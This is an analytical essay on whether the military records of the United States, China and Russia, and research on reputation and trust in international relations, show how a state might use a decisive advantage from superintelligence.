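### Repression at home and force abroad

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reaches the opposite conclusion, mostly from how China's government treats its own people. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he says he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, but he distrusts it because it put a million Uyghurs in camps, crushed Hong Kong's freedoms, watches its citizens on a vast scale and openly aims to take Taiwan. He concedes that a China with superintelligence might leave other countries alone, but he thinks the history of similar dictatorships is reason not to count on it.

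Aschenbrenner is especially afraid that a dictatorship with superintelligence would be permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who might refuse an order or join a coup. A ruler with an obedient robot army and near-perfect lie detection would not face that risk. Aschenbrenner says he favours democracy because he doesn't know which values are right, and wants a system in which people can correct their mistakes.

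Xinjiang is relevant to foreign policy because the people in the camps couldn't stop the Chinese government, just as Grenada and Panama couldn't stop the United States from invading. How a government treats people who can't resist it is probably the closest available evidence of how it would use a decisive strategic advantage, and in both cases the evidence is discouraging. But repression at home and aggression abroad don't always go together. The United States has overthrown foreign governments while its own citizens enjoyed far more freedom than China's do. The Chinese Communist Party may repress Uyghurs because it sees separatism as a threat to its rule, and it would have no such motive in Brazil unless it came to see foreign critics as a threat too.

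Users of LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who work on AI safety, debated the same comparison in 2025 in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* The person who asked, a citizen of neither country, wanted to know how outsiders would fare under each. Some users argued that Chinese censorship would make the world less likely to hear about accidents and reckless decisions in AI development, and one cited the suppression of information about the origins of COVID. Others argued that American presidents have to deal with voters, courts and a free press, which might stop someone from using an early AGI to seize power, and that elections would give Americans a few chances to change direction before anyone's control became permanent.

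Several users were unconvinced. One replied that the leading laboratories publish little, whatever country they are in. Another expected either government to take over its country's projects as they neared superintelligence, much as it would if a private company were about to build the first nuclear bomb, so the good intentions of American engineers would matter little. The same user thought Americans would be better off if America won, but did not think Trump cared more about foreigners than the Communist Party did. A defender of China's system argued that it also has checks, because mass discontent can force the Party to correct its course.

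The argument about checks is more persuasive for the years before anyone has a decisive advantage, when a court or a newspaper might expose a dangerous project. It is less persuasive as a reassurance to foreigners, because American presidents ordered all seven attacks on Wright's list while Congress, the courts and the press were working. If a robot army would free a Chinese ruler from needing his soldiers' consent, it would also free an American president from needing it.

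Hong Kong is the only case in the thread that bears directly on compliance. One user considers the crackdown there a breach of the treaty under which Britain handed the territory back. Beijing rejects that reading, but the case resembles the commitment problem because Britain had little power to enforce China's promises after the handover.

Two other users question the comparison itself. One thinks people should ask whether a government's laboratories could control superintelligence before asking what the government would do with it, and sees much less work on control in China. (Someone else answered with a 2024 report by the research group Concordia AI, which found that Chinese experts do discuss AI safety, including the risk of extinction.) The second user points out that nobody is really choosing which country gets AGI. The practical choice may be whether China gets it three to six months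 after the United States or six to twelve months after. Someone certain that American control would be better would still have to decide whether a few extra months of it were worth the dangers of a faster race.

### How researchers count

Wright chose his cases himself, using a legal test. Political scientists prefer written coding rules that they can apply to every state. The best-known rules come from the Correlates of War project, which has recorded international conflicts since the 1960s. Its *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* defines a dispute as a set of connected incidents in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force explicitly directed at another state's government, officials, forces, property or territory. Researchers rate each dispute by its most hostile action, on a scale from no military action through threats, displays and uses of force to war. Several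 smaller uses of force can add up to a war even if no single incident would qualify.

Douglas Gibler and Steven Miller rebuilt these data and, in *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation Dataset, 1816-2014* (2024), say that they corrected thousands of errors in the existing records. They call their cases confrontations. According to Our World in Data's *States involved in interstate conflicts* (2023), they kept most of the Correlates of War rules but added a category for sustained battles and estimated a range of deaths for every event. They also no longer record the start of a war as an action in itself, only threats, displays and uses of force.

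Most of what these researchers count is far less serious than war. *Summary Statistics of the Militarized Interstate Participant (MIP) Data Set* (Gibler and Miller, 2023) breaks down 4,711 entries, each covering one state's part in one confrontation. The state lost nobody in three-quarters of the entries and took no military action in a fifth, as can happen when a state is only the target. Only 8% of the entries reached the level of a battle. A state with 200 confrontations has therefore been in far fewer than 200 wars, and it may have been the target in many of those confrontations.

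The Military Intervention Project covers only the United States. Kushi and Toft (2023), in *Introducing the Military Intervention Project*, combined several earlier definitions of intervention and wrote a documented history of each case. They found almost 400 American interventions between 1776 and 2019, about twice as many as in the dispute data. Responsible Statecraft (2022), an online magazine that favours a less military foreign policy, gives the exact total as 392, including threats, displays of force and covert operations. About 34% of the cases were in Latin America and the Caribbean, 23% in East Asia and the Pacific, and 14% in the Middle East and North Africa.

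The project's own figures for the same country changed a great deal as the work went on. An earlier description, the Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Intervention Project (MIP)*, gave more than 500 interventions, over a third of them after 1999, which would be more than 165 in under two decades. The published version puts a little over a quarter of its 392 cases after the Cold War, or roughly 100 in almost three decades.

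Nobody has built an equivalent dataset for China or Russia, so the figure of 392 has no proper counterpart. Comparing it with China's few invasions would mean comparing American threats with Chinese wars. Kisangani and Pickering's *International Military Intervention, 1989-2005* avoids some of this problem by counting only cases in which a state's regular forces crossed an international boundary. It records 447 such cases by all states combined in those 17 years.

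### China since 1979

Wright's claim about China is wrong as he words it. China's invading army left Vietnam in March 1979, but the two countries kept fighting along the border for about a decade. In 1984 Chinese troops seized a group of hills in northern Vietnam, and by Vietnamese accounts the battles and shelling around them killed thousands of people. In March 1988 Chinese sailors killed 64 Vietnamese at Johnson South Reef, in the Spratly Islands, and China has held the reef since.

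More recent incidents have been smaller. In June 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan valley, where the two countries have never agreed on a border. Twenty Indians died, and China later acknowledged that four of its soldiers had died. China gained control of Scarborough Shoal after a standoff with the Philippines in 2012, and Chinese coast guard ships have since rammed Philippine vessels and fired water cannon at them. Chinese forces fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan in 1995, 1996 and 2022.

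Wright could reply that most of these places were in dispute, and that most governments do not recognize Taiwan as a sovereign state. Correlates of War does treat Taiwan as a state, so Chinese threats against it can count as disputes. Counting only invasions therefore gives China almost no conflicts since the 1980s, while including clashes and shows of force gives it quite a few.

A narrower version of Wright's claim is true. Since 1979 American forces have removed the leaders of Grenada, Panama, Iraq and Venezuela, while Chinese forces have not removed any foreign leader. This is probably the difference between the two records that matters most to Beijing, which fears regime change. Nearly all of China's uses of force have concerned territory it claims. That should reassure Brazil more than India or the Philippines. It does not reassure Taiwan at all, because China could not take the island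 without removing its government.

### Venezuela and the law

On 3 January 2026, American forces struck targets in and around Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, and flew them to New York to face drug charges. Wright calls this an unprovoked invasion. American officials described it as a law-enforcement operation with military support, because American prosecutors had already indicted Maduro. The United States had also refused for years to recognize him as Venezuela's lawful president.

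The American position is weak under the UN Charter. The Security Council had not authorized the attack. Self-defence requires an armed attack, and most international lawyers do not think drug trafficking is one. An indictment lets an American court try a man who comes before it, but it does not permit American troops to seize him in another country. Venezuela's government could have made the raid lawful by consenting to it, but its officials condemned it.

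The refusal to recognize Maduro helps Washington more on the separate question of whether he can claim the immunity that courts normally give to a sitting head of state. American courts denied that immunity to Manuel Noriega after American troops captured him in Panama. Whether the president needed approval from Congress is also a separate question, one of American law. Even if a court decided both questions in Washington's favour, that would not make the attack legal under the Charter, so Wright has good grounds for putting Venezuela on his list.

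The raid is evidence to a rival that the American government will seize a foreign leader, despite the Charter, when it expects to suffer little as a result. This matters to Beijing mainly if AI could one day let the United States carry out such a raid on China with little harm to itself.

A list of illegal attacks is also a poor measure of harm. The air strike of 2020 killed ten people, and the invasion of Iraq in 2003 began a war that killed more than 100,000, yet each counts as one violation on Wright's list. The camps in Xinjiang held a million people by Aschenbrenner's figure, but a count of attacks leaves them out because they weren't an attack on another state. Wright's extraterrestrial was asked about damage, so it would have to count the camps.

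### Which power comes first

Gibler and Miller apply the same rules to every state, so their totals allow a fairer comparison. Between 1816 and 2014, the United States took part in 269 confrontations, more than any other country. Russia took part in 255. China took part in 184, fewer than Britain.

These totals cover different lengths of time, because the first American case dates from 1816, the first Russian one from 1821 and the first Chinese one from 1862. One way to adjust for this is to compare the share of years since its first case in which each state was involved in at least one confrontation. China, which has the lowest total of the three, has the highest share, at 77% (118 of 153 years). The share is 72% for the United States (144 of 199) and 69% for Russia (133 of 194).

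That result is also unfair to China because the data include confrontations in which China was the target, such as Japan's invasions in the 1930s. The economic historians Mark Harrison and Nikolaus Wolf instead counted conflicts by which country started them. According to The Journalist's Resource's *The frequency of wars*, they found that Russia and the Soviet Union originated 219 conflicts between 1870 and 2001, the United States 161 and China 151. They counted pairs of countries, so a state that confronts three others at once can add three to its total. They also included displays of force and set no minimum number of deaths, so many of their conflicts are not wars in the usual sense.

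| Measure | United States | Russia | China | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontations, 1816–2014 (Gibler and Miller) | 269 | 255 | 184 | United States |
| Confrontations per year since first case | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.20 | United States |
| Share of years since first case with a confrontation | 72% | 69% | 77% | China |
| Conflicts originated, 1870–2001 (Harrison and Wolf) | 161 | 219 | 151 | Russia |

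Each of the three powers ranks first on at least one measure, so a writer can make any of them look the most warlike by choosing which measure to cite.

Adjusting for capability changes the order again. A state with aircraft carriers, overseas bases and dozens of allies has more opportunities to use force than a state that can barely send its army abroad. The American total of 269 is 1.46 times China's 184. If the United States had, on average, more than 1.46 times as many opportunities as China, it used a smaller share of them than China did. With twice as many, its adjusted total would be about 135, below China's 184. On Harrison and Wolf's count, China would come out ahead if the United States had just 7% more opportunities.

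The United States' actual military advantage has been much larger than that in recent decades. The Center for Strategic Studies quotes a 2007 estimate that the country spent about as much on defence as the rest of the world combined. Almost any adjustment for recent military power would therefore make the United States look less aggressive than the raw count does.

This adjustment is debatable. States choose how much to spend on their armed forces, and a government that builds carriers probably expects to use them, so dividing its wars by its carriers would give it credit for having armed itself. The harm to the people it bombs also depends on the total number of wars, not the number per carrier. With transformative AI, both the total and the rate would matter, because the technology could multiply a state's opportunities to use force. A state that rarely takes such opportunities might still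 use force more often than it does now if it had ten times as many.

Russia's case shows that a simple list can be badly misleading. By Wright's test, Russia has committed about four major attacks since China's invasion of Vietnam: Afghanistan in December 1979, Georgia in 2008, and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022. The United States has committed seven, but few people would conclude that Russia is the more restrained of the two. Russia has annexed land it captured, which the United States did not do in any of the cases on Wright's list, and Russia's two longest wars killed enormous numbers of people. Gibler and Miller's data end in 2014, so they omit the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

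### The chances that nobody counted

These datasets all record occasions on which states threatened or used force, but not occasions on which a state could have attacked with acceptable losses and decided not to. Without a count of those, nobody can tell whether a state that rarely used force was peaceful or had few opportunities to attack.

Suppose a fairly aggressive state takes one in five of its opportunities to attack. If it has had only five opportunities, there is a 33% chance (0.8^5) that it has never attacked anyone. If it has had thirty, the chance is about 0.1%. A clean record is therefore stronger evidence of restraint the more opportunities a state has had to attack.

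It is hard to say which of these describes China since 1979. For much of that time it was poor, had no navy that could fight far from home, and faced American allies or bases along most of its coast. But it has also had weak neighbours on land, including Laos, Nepal and Mongolia, and has not attacked them. It has settled most of its land borders by negotiation, often accepting less than half of the disputed territory. This is better evidence of China's intentions than the lack of attacks on distant countries, which it was in no position to make. The evidence is still limited because, as Yoder argued, even a hostile rising state has reason to act peacefully.

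American history shows how quickly such restraint can end. In 1895 the United States had the world's largest economy but a small army and almost no overseas possessions. Within four years it had defeated Spain, taken the Philippines, Guam and Puerto Rico, and occupied Cuba. Its earlier lack of an overseas empire was a poor guide to what it would do with a modern navy.

The Soviet collapse left the United States without a military equal, providing a more recent test of how the country acts when constraints fall away. According to Kushi and Toft, half of all American interventions took place between 1950 and 2019, and over a quarter of the total came after the Cold War. With 392 interventions in all, that means about 98 from 1950 to 1991 and about 98 from 1992 to 2019, so the rate rose from roughly 2.3 to 3.5 a year.

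Kushi and Toft point out that if the United States intervened mainly to protect itself, one would expect fewer interventions after 1991, when it faced fewer threats. Part of the increase may reflect better records of small operations in recent years. Some of the interventions, such as those in Bosnia and Somalia, also had humanitarian justifications. Even so, this comparison is more useful than the total of 392 for judging American restraint, because it shows how the same country behaved as its power over others grew.

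A count of attacks leaves out some evidence on the other side. After 1945 American troops occupied Japan and much of western Germany, neither of which could resist, yet within ten years Japan and West Germany were self-governing, sovereign states. Aschenbrenner has something like this in mind when he says that the free world owes its peace to American preeminence. But the Soviet threat gave Washington a strong reason to want allies instead of subjects, and a United States with a decisive strategic advantage would have no such rival. Aschenbrenner also wants America to use its lead to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world, which China would probably regard as coercion.

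Changes of government weaken China's record as evidence more than they weaken America's. Gibler and Miller's Chinese total covers the Qing empire, the Republic and the People's Republic, which shared little besides territory. America has launched attacks since 1979 under presidents as different as Reagan and Clinton, so the pattern seems to depend more on the country than on any one leader, and it is more likely to continue. China's record depends more on a few men at the top of the Party. China's weak checks on its leaders, which worry people on LessWrong, would make it easier for a new leader to change course, and this is a reason to put less weight on its peaceful decades.

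The three powers' conduct towards each other may be the least useful evidence for predicting what one of them would do with a decisive advantage. *Summary Statistics of the Militarized Interstate Confrontation Truly Dyadic, Dyad-Year (MIC-TDD) Data* (Gibler and Miller, 2023) lists 61 years of confrontation between the United States and Russia, 51 between the United States and China, and 47 between Russia and China, counting a year twice if it contained two separate confrontations. These figures are among the highest for any pair of states, yet none of the three pairs has fought a full-scale war since both sides had nuclear weapons. American and Chinese armies fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953, more than a decade before China tested its first bomb. When Chinese and Soviet troops clashed on their border in 1969, both governments had the bomb, and they kept the fighting limited. Fear of retaliation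 is an obvious explanation, and a decisive strategic advantage would remove most of that fear.

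## Archives and statistics on whether past conduct shapes beliefs

A country's record of wars can affect its rivals' trust only if those rivals pay attention to it. Political scientists have argued for about thirty years over whether governments do. Most of the argument is about resolve, a state's willingness to risk war to get what it wants, because American leaders have often fought partly to prove theirs. Harry Truman, for example, said that failing to respond in Korea would invite aggression elsewhere.

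### Two sceptics in the archives

Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics* (1996), studied crises among the European powers before the First World War, including those over Morocco and Bosnia. His evidence was what statesmen and diplomats wrote about each other at the time. He looked at how they explained a rival's behaviour in one crisis and whether they used that explanation to predict its behaviour in the next. He counted a belief as a reputation only if it concerned the rival's character.

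Deterrence theory predicts that a state that backs down will look irresolute and face more demands. Mercer tested this against an idea from social psychology, that people attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they like to circumstances. Observers would then call a rival resolute when it stands firm but assume it had no choice when it backs down. If so, a state can hardly acquire a reputation for weakness among its enemies, and Mercer concluded that a reputation is not worth fighting for.

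The same psychology would make it very hard to earn trust. A rival would blame an attack on the attacker's character but attribute restraint to fear, poverty or lack of opportunity. Ole Holsti (1962) found something like this in the statements of John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state. When Soviet conduct became less hostile, Dulles tended to see it as a sign of weakness, and his general opinion of the Soviet Union barely changed.

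Mercer's strict definition is also the main weakness of his argument. If German officials thought Russia gave way over Bosnia in 1909 because its army was weak, and expected the army to stay weak, they would expect Russia to give way again. That belief would affect German policy just as a low opinion of Russian character would. Some leaders did think their concessions had done harm. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, told his colleagues that Germany had taken Russia's earlier concessions for weakness. Levy and Mulligan (2021), in *Why 1914 but Not Before?*, count such reputational interests among the causes of the war, along with changes in power and alliances in the Balkans. But Mercer asked what Germans actually believed, and Sazonov's remark is evidence only of what Russians thought they believed.

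Daryl Press compared two explanations of why leaders believe another state's threat. One is that the state has kept its word before. The other is that it has the power to carry out this threat and enough at stake to want to. The explanations predict different beliefs when a state with a poor record grows stronger, or one with a good record grows weaker.

In the 1930s Britain and France let Germany remilitarize the Rhineland, annex Austria and take part of Czechoslovakia. Daryl Press found from German evidence that Hitler's government believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it favoured Germany. He also studied the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962, using American and British archives. Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin in 1958, let the deadline pass, and did much the same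 in 1961. If past conduct shaped beliefs, Western officials should have taken him less seriously each time. Press found that Soviet threats became more credible to them as Soviet nuclear forces grew.

In August 1939 Hitler told his generals, "Our enemies are little worms. I saw them at Munich." This famous remark seems to contradict Press, but Hitler also spoke at length about British and French military weakness, so the speech fits either explanation.

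In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min used statistical text analysis on more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis. They found that Soviet actions affected the White House's view of Soviet resolve more than public or private Soviet statements did. This supports Press's view that officials watch what a rival is doing now, but it does not show how they used what the rival had done in earlier crises.

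Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2015) think Press missed the effect of past conduct by looking for it in what leaders say during a crisis. A state's behaviour in one dispute changes what others think it wants, and they may later rely on that conclusion without mentioning where it came from. An official who learned from the Suez crisis that Britain would not fight for distant possessions might say years later only that Britain had little interest in some islands. A researcher would record that as a judgement about interests rather than past conduct. Leaders in a crisis also talk mostly about new information because they have already taken earlier events into account.

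One example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. The Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, believed that Britain had negotiated over colonial disputes since Suez, most recently in Rhodesia, and would do so again. The Argentine government discussed this before it invaded, so a historian who read only the papers from the crisis itself would have found no direct sign that Britain's record mattered.

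### Do states that back down face more challenges?

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested whether a state's record affects how often others start disputes with it. They used the Correlates of War records of 2,332 militarized disputes from 1816 to 2001 and counted each pair of countries once for each possible challenger, so the United States challenging China was a separate case from China challenging the United States. They coded a country as having a bad reputation if it yielded without using force. This measure was 1 in the year after the country yielded and fell by 0.1 a year until it reached zero.

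A country that had yielded the year before was more than two and a half times as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded in ten years. Some countries are in more disputes than others, and so have more chances both to yield and to be challenged. Allowing for this reduced the effect, but a country that had yielded was still more than twice as likely to be challenged. Victory had the opposite effect. A country that had not fought and won in the previous ten years was 50% more likely to be challenged than one that had done so the year before.

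Three further results show how far such reputations spread:

- Countries other than the one it had yielded to were about 60% more likely to challenge a state that had backed down, compared with more than 100% when the original challenger was included.
- Yielding in a dispute over territory made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely. Yielding over something else had a much smaller effect on territorial challenges, which was not statistically significant.
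- Replacing the leader who had yielded made no detectable difference.

The main problem is selection, because states do not yield at random. Declining strength may lead a government to back down and also attract new challenges. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo controlled for military and economic capability, and in one test for all lasting differences between pairs of countries. Neither control would account for a new weakness that the capability figures missed. The territorial result makes general weakness a less likely explanation, because a weak state should attract territorial challenges whatever it had yielded over. But the figure of fifteen may partly reflect challengers that got some of the land they wanted and came back for the rest.

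These findings are probably enough to reject the claim that governments ignore the past. They are much weaker evidence about trust, since states may hesitate to challenge another state simply because they fear it.

### Learning from how a rival treats others

*Reputation and Interstate Conflict* (Crescenzi, 2007) examines more directly whether a government learns from what a rival does to other countries, which is the question raised by American attacks on Venezuela and Iran. In the model, governments do learn from such actions, and they learn more when the other country's situation resembles their own. Beijing would therefore learn less from an attack on a small state without nuclear weapons than from pressure on a large state with them.

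Crescenzi found that two states were more likely to come into conflict when at least one had a reputation for hostility. In a study of wars that broke out between 1817 and 2000, he and two co-authors found that a history of conflict between two countries considerably raised the odds of war between them, and that a record of conflict with third parties also raised those odds.

Aggressive states could produce these results even if nobody paid attention to their records. A country that attacks one neighbour is more likely than average to attack another, whatever the second neighbour believes. To show that beliefs matter, a researcher needs evidence of what governments thought. Crescenzi's *How Reputation Matters in International Relations* cites Tsar Alexander I, who expected Napoleon to invade Russia in 1812 partly because of how Napoleon had treated other states. That is the right kind of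 evidence, but it is one case, and Napoleon was an unusually clear example of an expansionist ruler.

In *The Beholders of Time*, Carl Lawrence found that a reputation for aggression was associated with shorter wars. Lawrence had expected longer ones, which would make sense if opponents doubted that an aggressor would respect a peace settlement. The result is a reason to be cautious about simple accounts of how distrust works, though it could also mean that aggressors pick opponents they can beat quickly.

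### Why the strong often fail to coerce

If power alone made threats effective, the strongest states should succeed most often. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists 210 cases in which one state demanded a change from another and threatened force if it refused. The target complied fully in 87 of them, or 41%. *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025) puts the historical success rate of such threats at 35%.

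| State making the threat | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Did not spend more than the target | 47 | 60% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target did not | 33 | 18% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 46% |

Only six threats by a nuclear state against a non-nuclear one succeeded. The Soviet Union made two of them, against France in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and the United States made the other four, against the Dominican Republic, Haiti, Yugoslavia and Iraq.

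*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) attributes the pattern to the target's fear that giving in may mark it as easy to push around and so bring further demands. A challenger could offset this fear by asking for less or offering something in return, but a strong challenger tends to underestimate the problem and offers too little. The explanation implies that threats often fail because the target believes the challenger could carry out the threat but does not trust the challenger to stop at one concession.

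Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* gives another explanation that does not depend on reputation. A strong state demands more, and so is refused more often, because a refusal would do it less harm. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. The target will concede up to the amount it expects to lose by fighting, plus the damage it expects from the war. The challenger does not know how much damage the target expects, only that it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40. A challenger with a 40% chance of winning and expected damage of 20 does best to demand 50, and the target refuses 25% of the time. A challenger with a 70% chance of winning and expected damage of 4 does best to demand 88, and the target refuses 45% of the time.

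Sechser applies both explanations to the Soviet Union and Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base, islands and land near Leningrad. He thought Finland would not dare to fight, and changed his demands little during months of talks. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, but Finland ceded more territory than Stalin had first demanded. A strong state can therefore conquer after its threat fails, so the low success rate of such threats should give little reassurance to anyone facing a rival with a decisive strategic advantage.

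Selection affects these figures too. Sechser's data include only explicit threats, and very strong states often get what they want without making one, so the threats he counted may be aimed mostly at stubborn opponents. The comparison includes just 33 cases of nuclear advantage and has no controls, so it can't show that power causes threats to fail. But the figures do make it hard to believe that targets consider only the balance of power.

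The evidence on threats also gives little support to fighting in one country to impress another. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo have defended the importance of reputation in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs. A critic replied in the same magazine that the way states respond to threats is inconsistent with the idea that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce the next, but accepted that America's past behaviour probably influences potential adversaries in some way.

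### What leaders notice and what analysts notice

Beliefs about a rival's long-term intentions are closer to trust than beliefs about its resolve are. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo examined how British officials formed beliefs about Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s, and how the Carter administration and the second-term Reagan administration formed theirs about the Soviet Union's. She read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials.

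Yarhi-Milo compared several accounts of how observers judge a rival. One is that they look at its costly actions, such as interventions, withdrawals and arms agreements. Another is that they look at the size of its armed forces. Her own account, selective attention, is that leaders and intelligence services notice different things. She checked whether beliefs changed when each account predicted they would, and whether officials gave the corresponding reasons. Her account fitted all three cases better than the others did.

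Officials in the Carter administration drew different conclusions from the same Soviet conduct. The Soviet Union intervened directly in Ethiopia in 1978, signed the SALT II treaty limiting nuclear forces in June 1979, and invaded Afghanistan that December. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, distrusted Moscow from early on and took its intervention in Ethiopia as proof that it was expansionist. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, gave more weight to local causes. Jimmy Carter changed his mind most abruptly after the invasion of Afghanistan. He said in a television interview that it had altered his view of Soviet goals more than anything else the Soviets had done while he was in office.

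Past conduct did shape beliefs, but much less evenly than Bayes' rule would suggest. Brzezinski and Vance disagreed about whether Soviet conduct in Ethiopia revealed anything. Some of that difference is compatible with Bayes' rule, since two people who start with different theories of Soviet behaviour can reasonably draw different lessons from the same event. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) goes further, arguing that some leaders ignore costly actions altogether and are swayed by vivid impressions that prove very little.

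Personal meetings provided the strongest of those impressions. Ronald Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly from 1985 and came to believe he was a different kind of Soviet leader. At the Moscow summit in 1988, Reagan said his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era, months before Gorbachev announced his largest unilateral troop cuts. Impressions from meetings can also be badly wrong. After first meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word."

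Intelligence services relied much more on military capabilities. They can photograph, count and track missiles and divisions over many years, and they become expert at it. When a president asks what a rival intends, analysts tend to answer with what they know best. During Reagan's second term, American intelligence was slower than Reagan to revise its view of Soviet intentions because the Soviet arsenal was still there. Yarhi-Milo told Gabriel Debenedetti (2016), in *Q&A*, that a leader's intuition sometimes has more effect than intelligence reports.

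Diplomats and soldiers differ as well. Casler (2021) analysed two collections of American national security documents and found that concerns about credibility affected which group gave leaders more hawkish advice. He attributes the difference to what each organization teaches its members to care about. A phrase like "Washington believed" can therefore hide a serious disagreement. If a future president trusted China's leader on AI, American intelligence agencies might still count Chinese data centres and conclude the opposite.

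Yarhi-Milo did not ask which observers were right, and all her cases involve Western democracies judging dictatorships. She chose them partly because the records available from non-democracies were too poor for a similar study. The evidence on how Washington has judged Moscow is therefore much better than the evidence on how Beijing judges Washington.

### Missed chances and personal trust

If governments explain away a rival's restraint, they will probably miss some agreements that both sides want. In *Anatomy of Mistrust* (1997), Deborah Larson argues that this happened several times in the Cold War. She counts a failed negotiation as a missed chance only if both governments wanted an agreement and a plausible change in what they did would have been enough to produce one.

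The years after Stalin's death in 1953 are an important case for her. That April, Dwight Eisenhower said the Soviet Union could prove its sincerity through deeds, such as signing a treaty on Austria, which both sides' troops still occupied. Moscow signed the treaty in May 1955 and withdrew its troops. Also that May, it accepted several Western proposals on disarmament, but in September the United States suspended its earlier positions, including some the Soviets had just moved towards. The Soviet Union had done one of the things Eisenhower named, but gained little trust by it.

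Larson's argument is hard to prove because it requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. Some Soviet offers were probably meant to keep West Germany out of the Western alliance, and an American government that accepted them might have discovered this too late. Historians need documents from both capitals to tell whether a rejected offer was a missed chance or a trap, and the Soviet ones are still incomplete.

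In *Trusting Enemies*, Nicholas Wheeler (2018) argues that leaders can sometimes overcome this suspicion by meeting. In his account, a bond formed face to face lets each leader believe that the other's signals are sincere, so trust may have to come before a costly signal can work. His main example of success is Reagan and Gorbachev. He contrasts them with Barack Obama, who reached out to Iran but formed no such bond with its leaders.

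Wheeler's other main case shows the limits of personal trust. India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, travelled to Lahore in February 1999 to meet his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif, and the two signed a declaration on reducing nuclear risks. Pakistani troops were meanwhile moving into Indian-held positions near Kargil, and the two countries were fighting there by May. How much Sharif knew about the operation is disputed. Even if Sharif was sincere, Vajpayee also needed to trust the Pakistani army.

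Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Leaders may meet more often because relations are already improving, and may later credit a friendship for decisions they had other reasons to make. Chamberlain's letter shows that feeling someone can be trusted is poor evidence that they deserve it.

### Honesty and restraint

Jonathan Renshon, Dafoe and Huth define a reputation as a belief about a trait. A state can have several reputations at once, and the same act can improve one while damaging another. The American-led victory over Iraq in 1991 presumably made American threats more believable, but not necessarily American promises of restraint. Research has concentrated on threats, and a 2024 review by NIDS, Japan's defence research institute, still introduces reputation mainly as a factor in deterrence and coercion.

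Trust that a state will comply with an agreement depends on its reputation for keeping its word, and there is reasonable evidence that such reputations matter. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo report in *War on the Rocks* that countries that keep their alliance commitments attract more partners and get better terms than countries that break them. They also cite evidence that reputation affects government borrowing. In *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005), Anne Sartori argues that a state caught bluffing is less likely to be believed later, so states have a reason to be honest even when a lie would help in the present dispute.

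Press studied how Germans judged British and French threats in the 1930s, but the decade looks different when the question is whether a state is honest. British judgements of German promises changed sharply in March 1939, when Germany occupied what remained of the Czech lands even though Hitler had said he had no further territorial claims in Europe. Within days Chamberlain was publicly asking whether Hitler meant to dominate the world by force, and by the end of the month Britain had guaranteed Poland's independence. The occupation also made Germany stronger, so honesty was not the only consideration. But Hitler had broken his word to Chamberlain personally, and the occupation made it hard to keep claiming that he wanted only to unite Germans.

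These results don't transfer directly to an agreement on AI. A lender can usually see whether a government has paid, and an ally learns in a war whether its partner will help, but rivals may never discover a hidden training run. A state could keep an excellent reputation for compliance because nobody had caught it, so the value of its record depends on how likely its rivals were to detect a violation.

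There is much less evidence on whether governments believed that a rival would refrain from using an overwhelming advantage. Crescenzi's work suggests that a state's hostility towards some countries makes conflict with others more likely, and Sechser's suggests that states threatened by a stronger one worry about what it will demand next, but neither measures beliefs about restraint. The British and American occupation zones in Germany and American conduct after 1991 show what states did with superior power, but few researchers have tested what rivals concluded from these cases.

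Rivals may also learn from how a government behaves at home. In 1981 Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, by Goldfien, Joseph and McManus, cites an aide to the Speaker of the House who reported that Soviet officials were impressed. They drew a conclusion about resolve, whereas Leopold Aschenbrenner cites the camps in Xinjiang to draw one about restraint, so the Reagan example does not show that governments generally infer restraint from conduct at home.

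### How to read trust in private records

Future historians who want to know whether trust over AI rose or fell should start with routine papers written before a crisis. If Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo are right, these are where officials are most likely to connect a rival's past conduct with its future behaviour. The most useful documents are intelligence estimates that carry a date, notes between a leader and close advisers, and the assumptions behind military plans. A memo asking for a larger budget is less useful, because its author has a reason to exaggerate the threat.

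The next step is to compare estimates from before and after a particular act, such as an intervention or a withdrawal, over a period in which the balance of power hardly changed. *Theories of Intentions and the Problem of Attention*, a chapter of *Knowing the Adversary*, gives five categories that could be used for this: a rival can appear expansionist with limited or unlimited aims, opportunistic with limited or unlimited aims, or content with the status quo. Trust has probably risen if several officials move the rival towards the status quo category and cite its conduct as the reason. If they say only that it has become weaker, they may trust it no more than before.

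Military plans are hard to interpret as evidence of what one government believes about another's intentions. The United States had a plan for war with the British Empire in the 1930s, when almost nobody in Washington expected one, because military staffs prepare for unlikely wars as well as likely ones. China rewrote its military guidelines in 1993 after watching the United States defeat Iraq. The change shows that Chinese planners had learned something about American weapons, but they could have made it without revising their view of American intentions. Decisions about forces and spending are better evidence of a government's beliefs than the existence of a plan.

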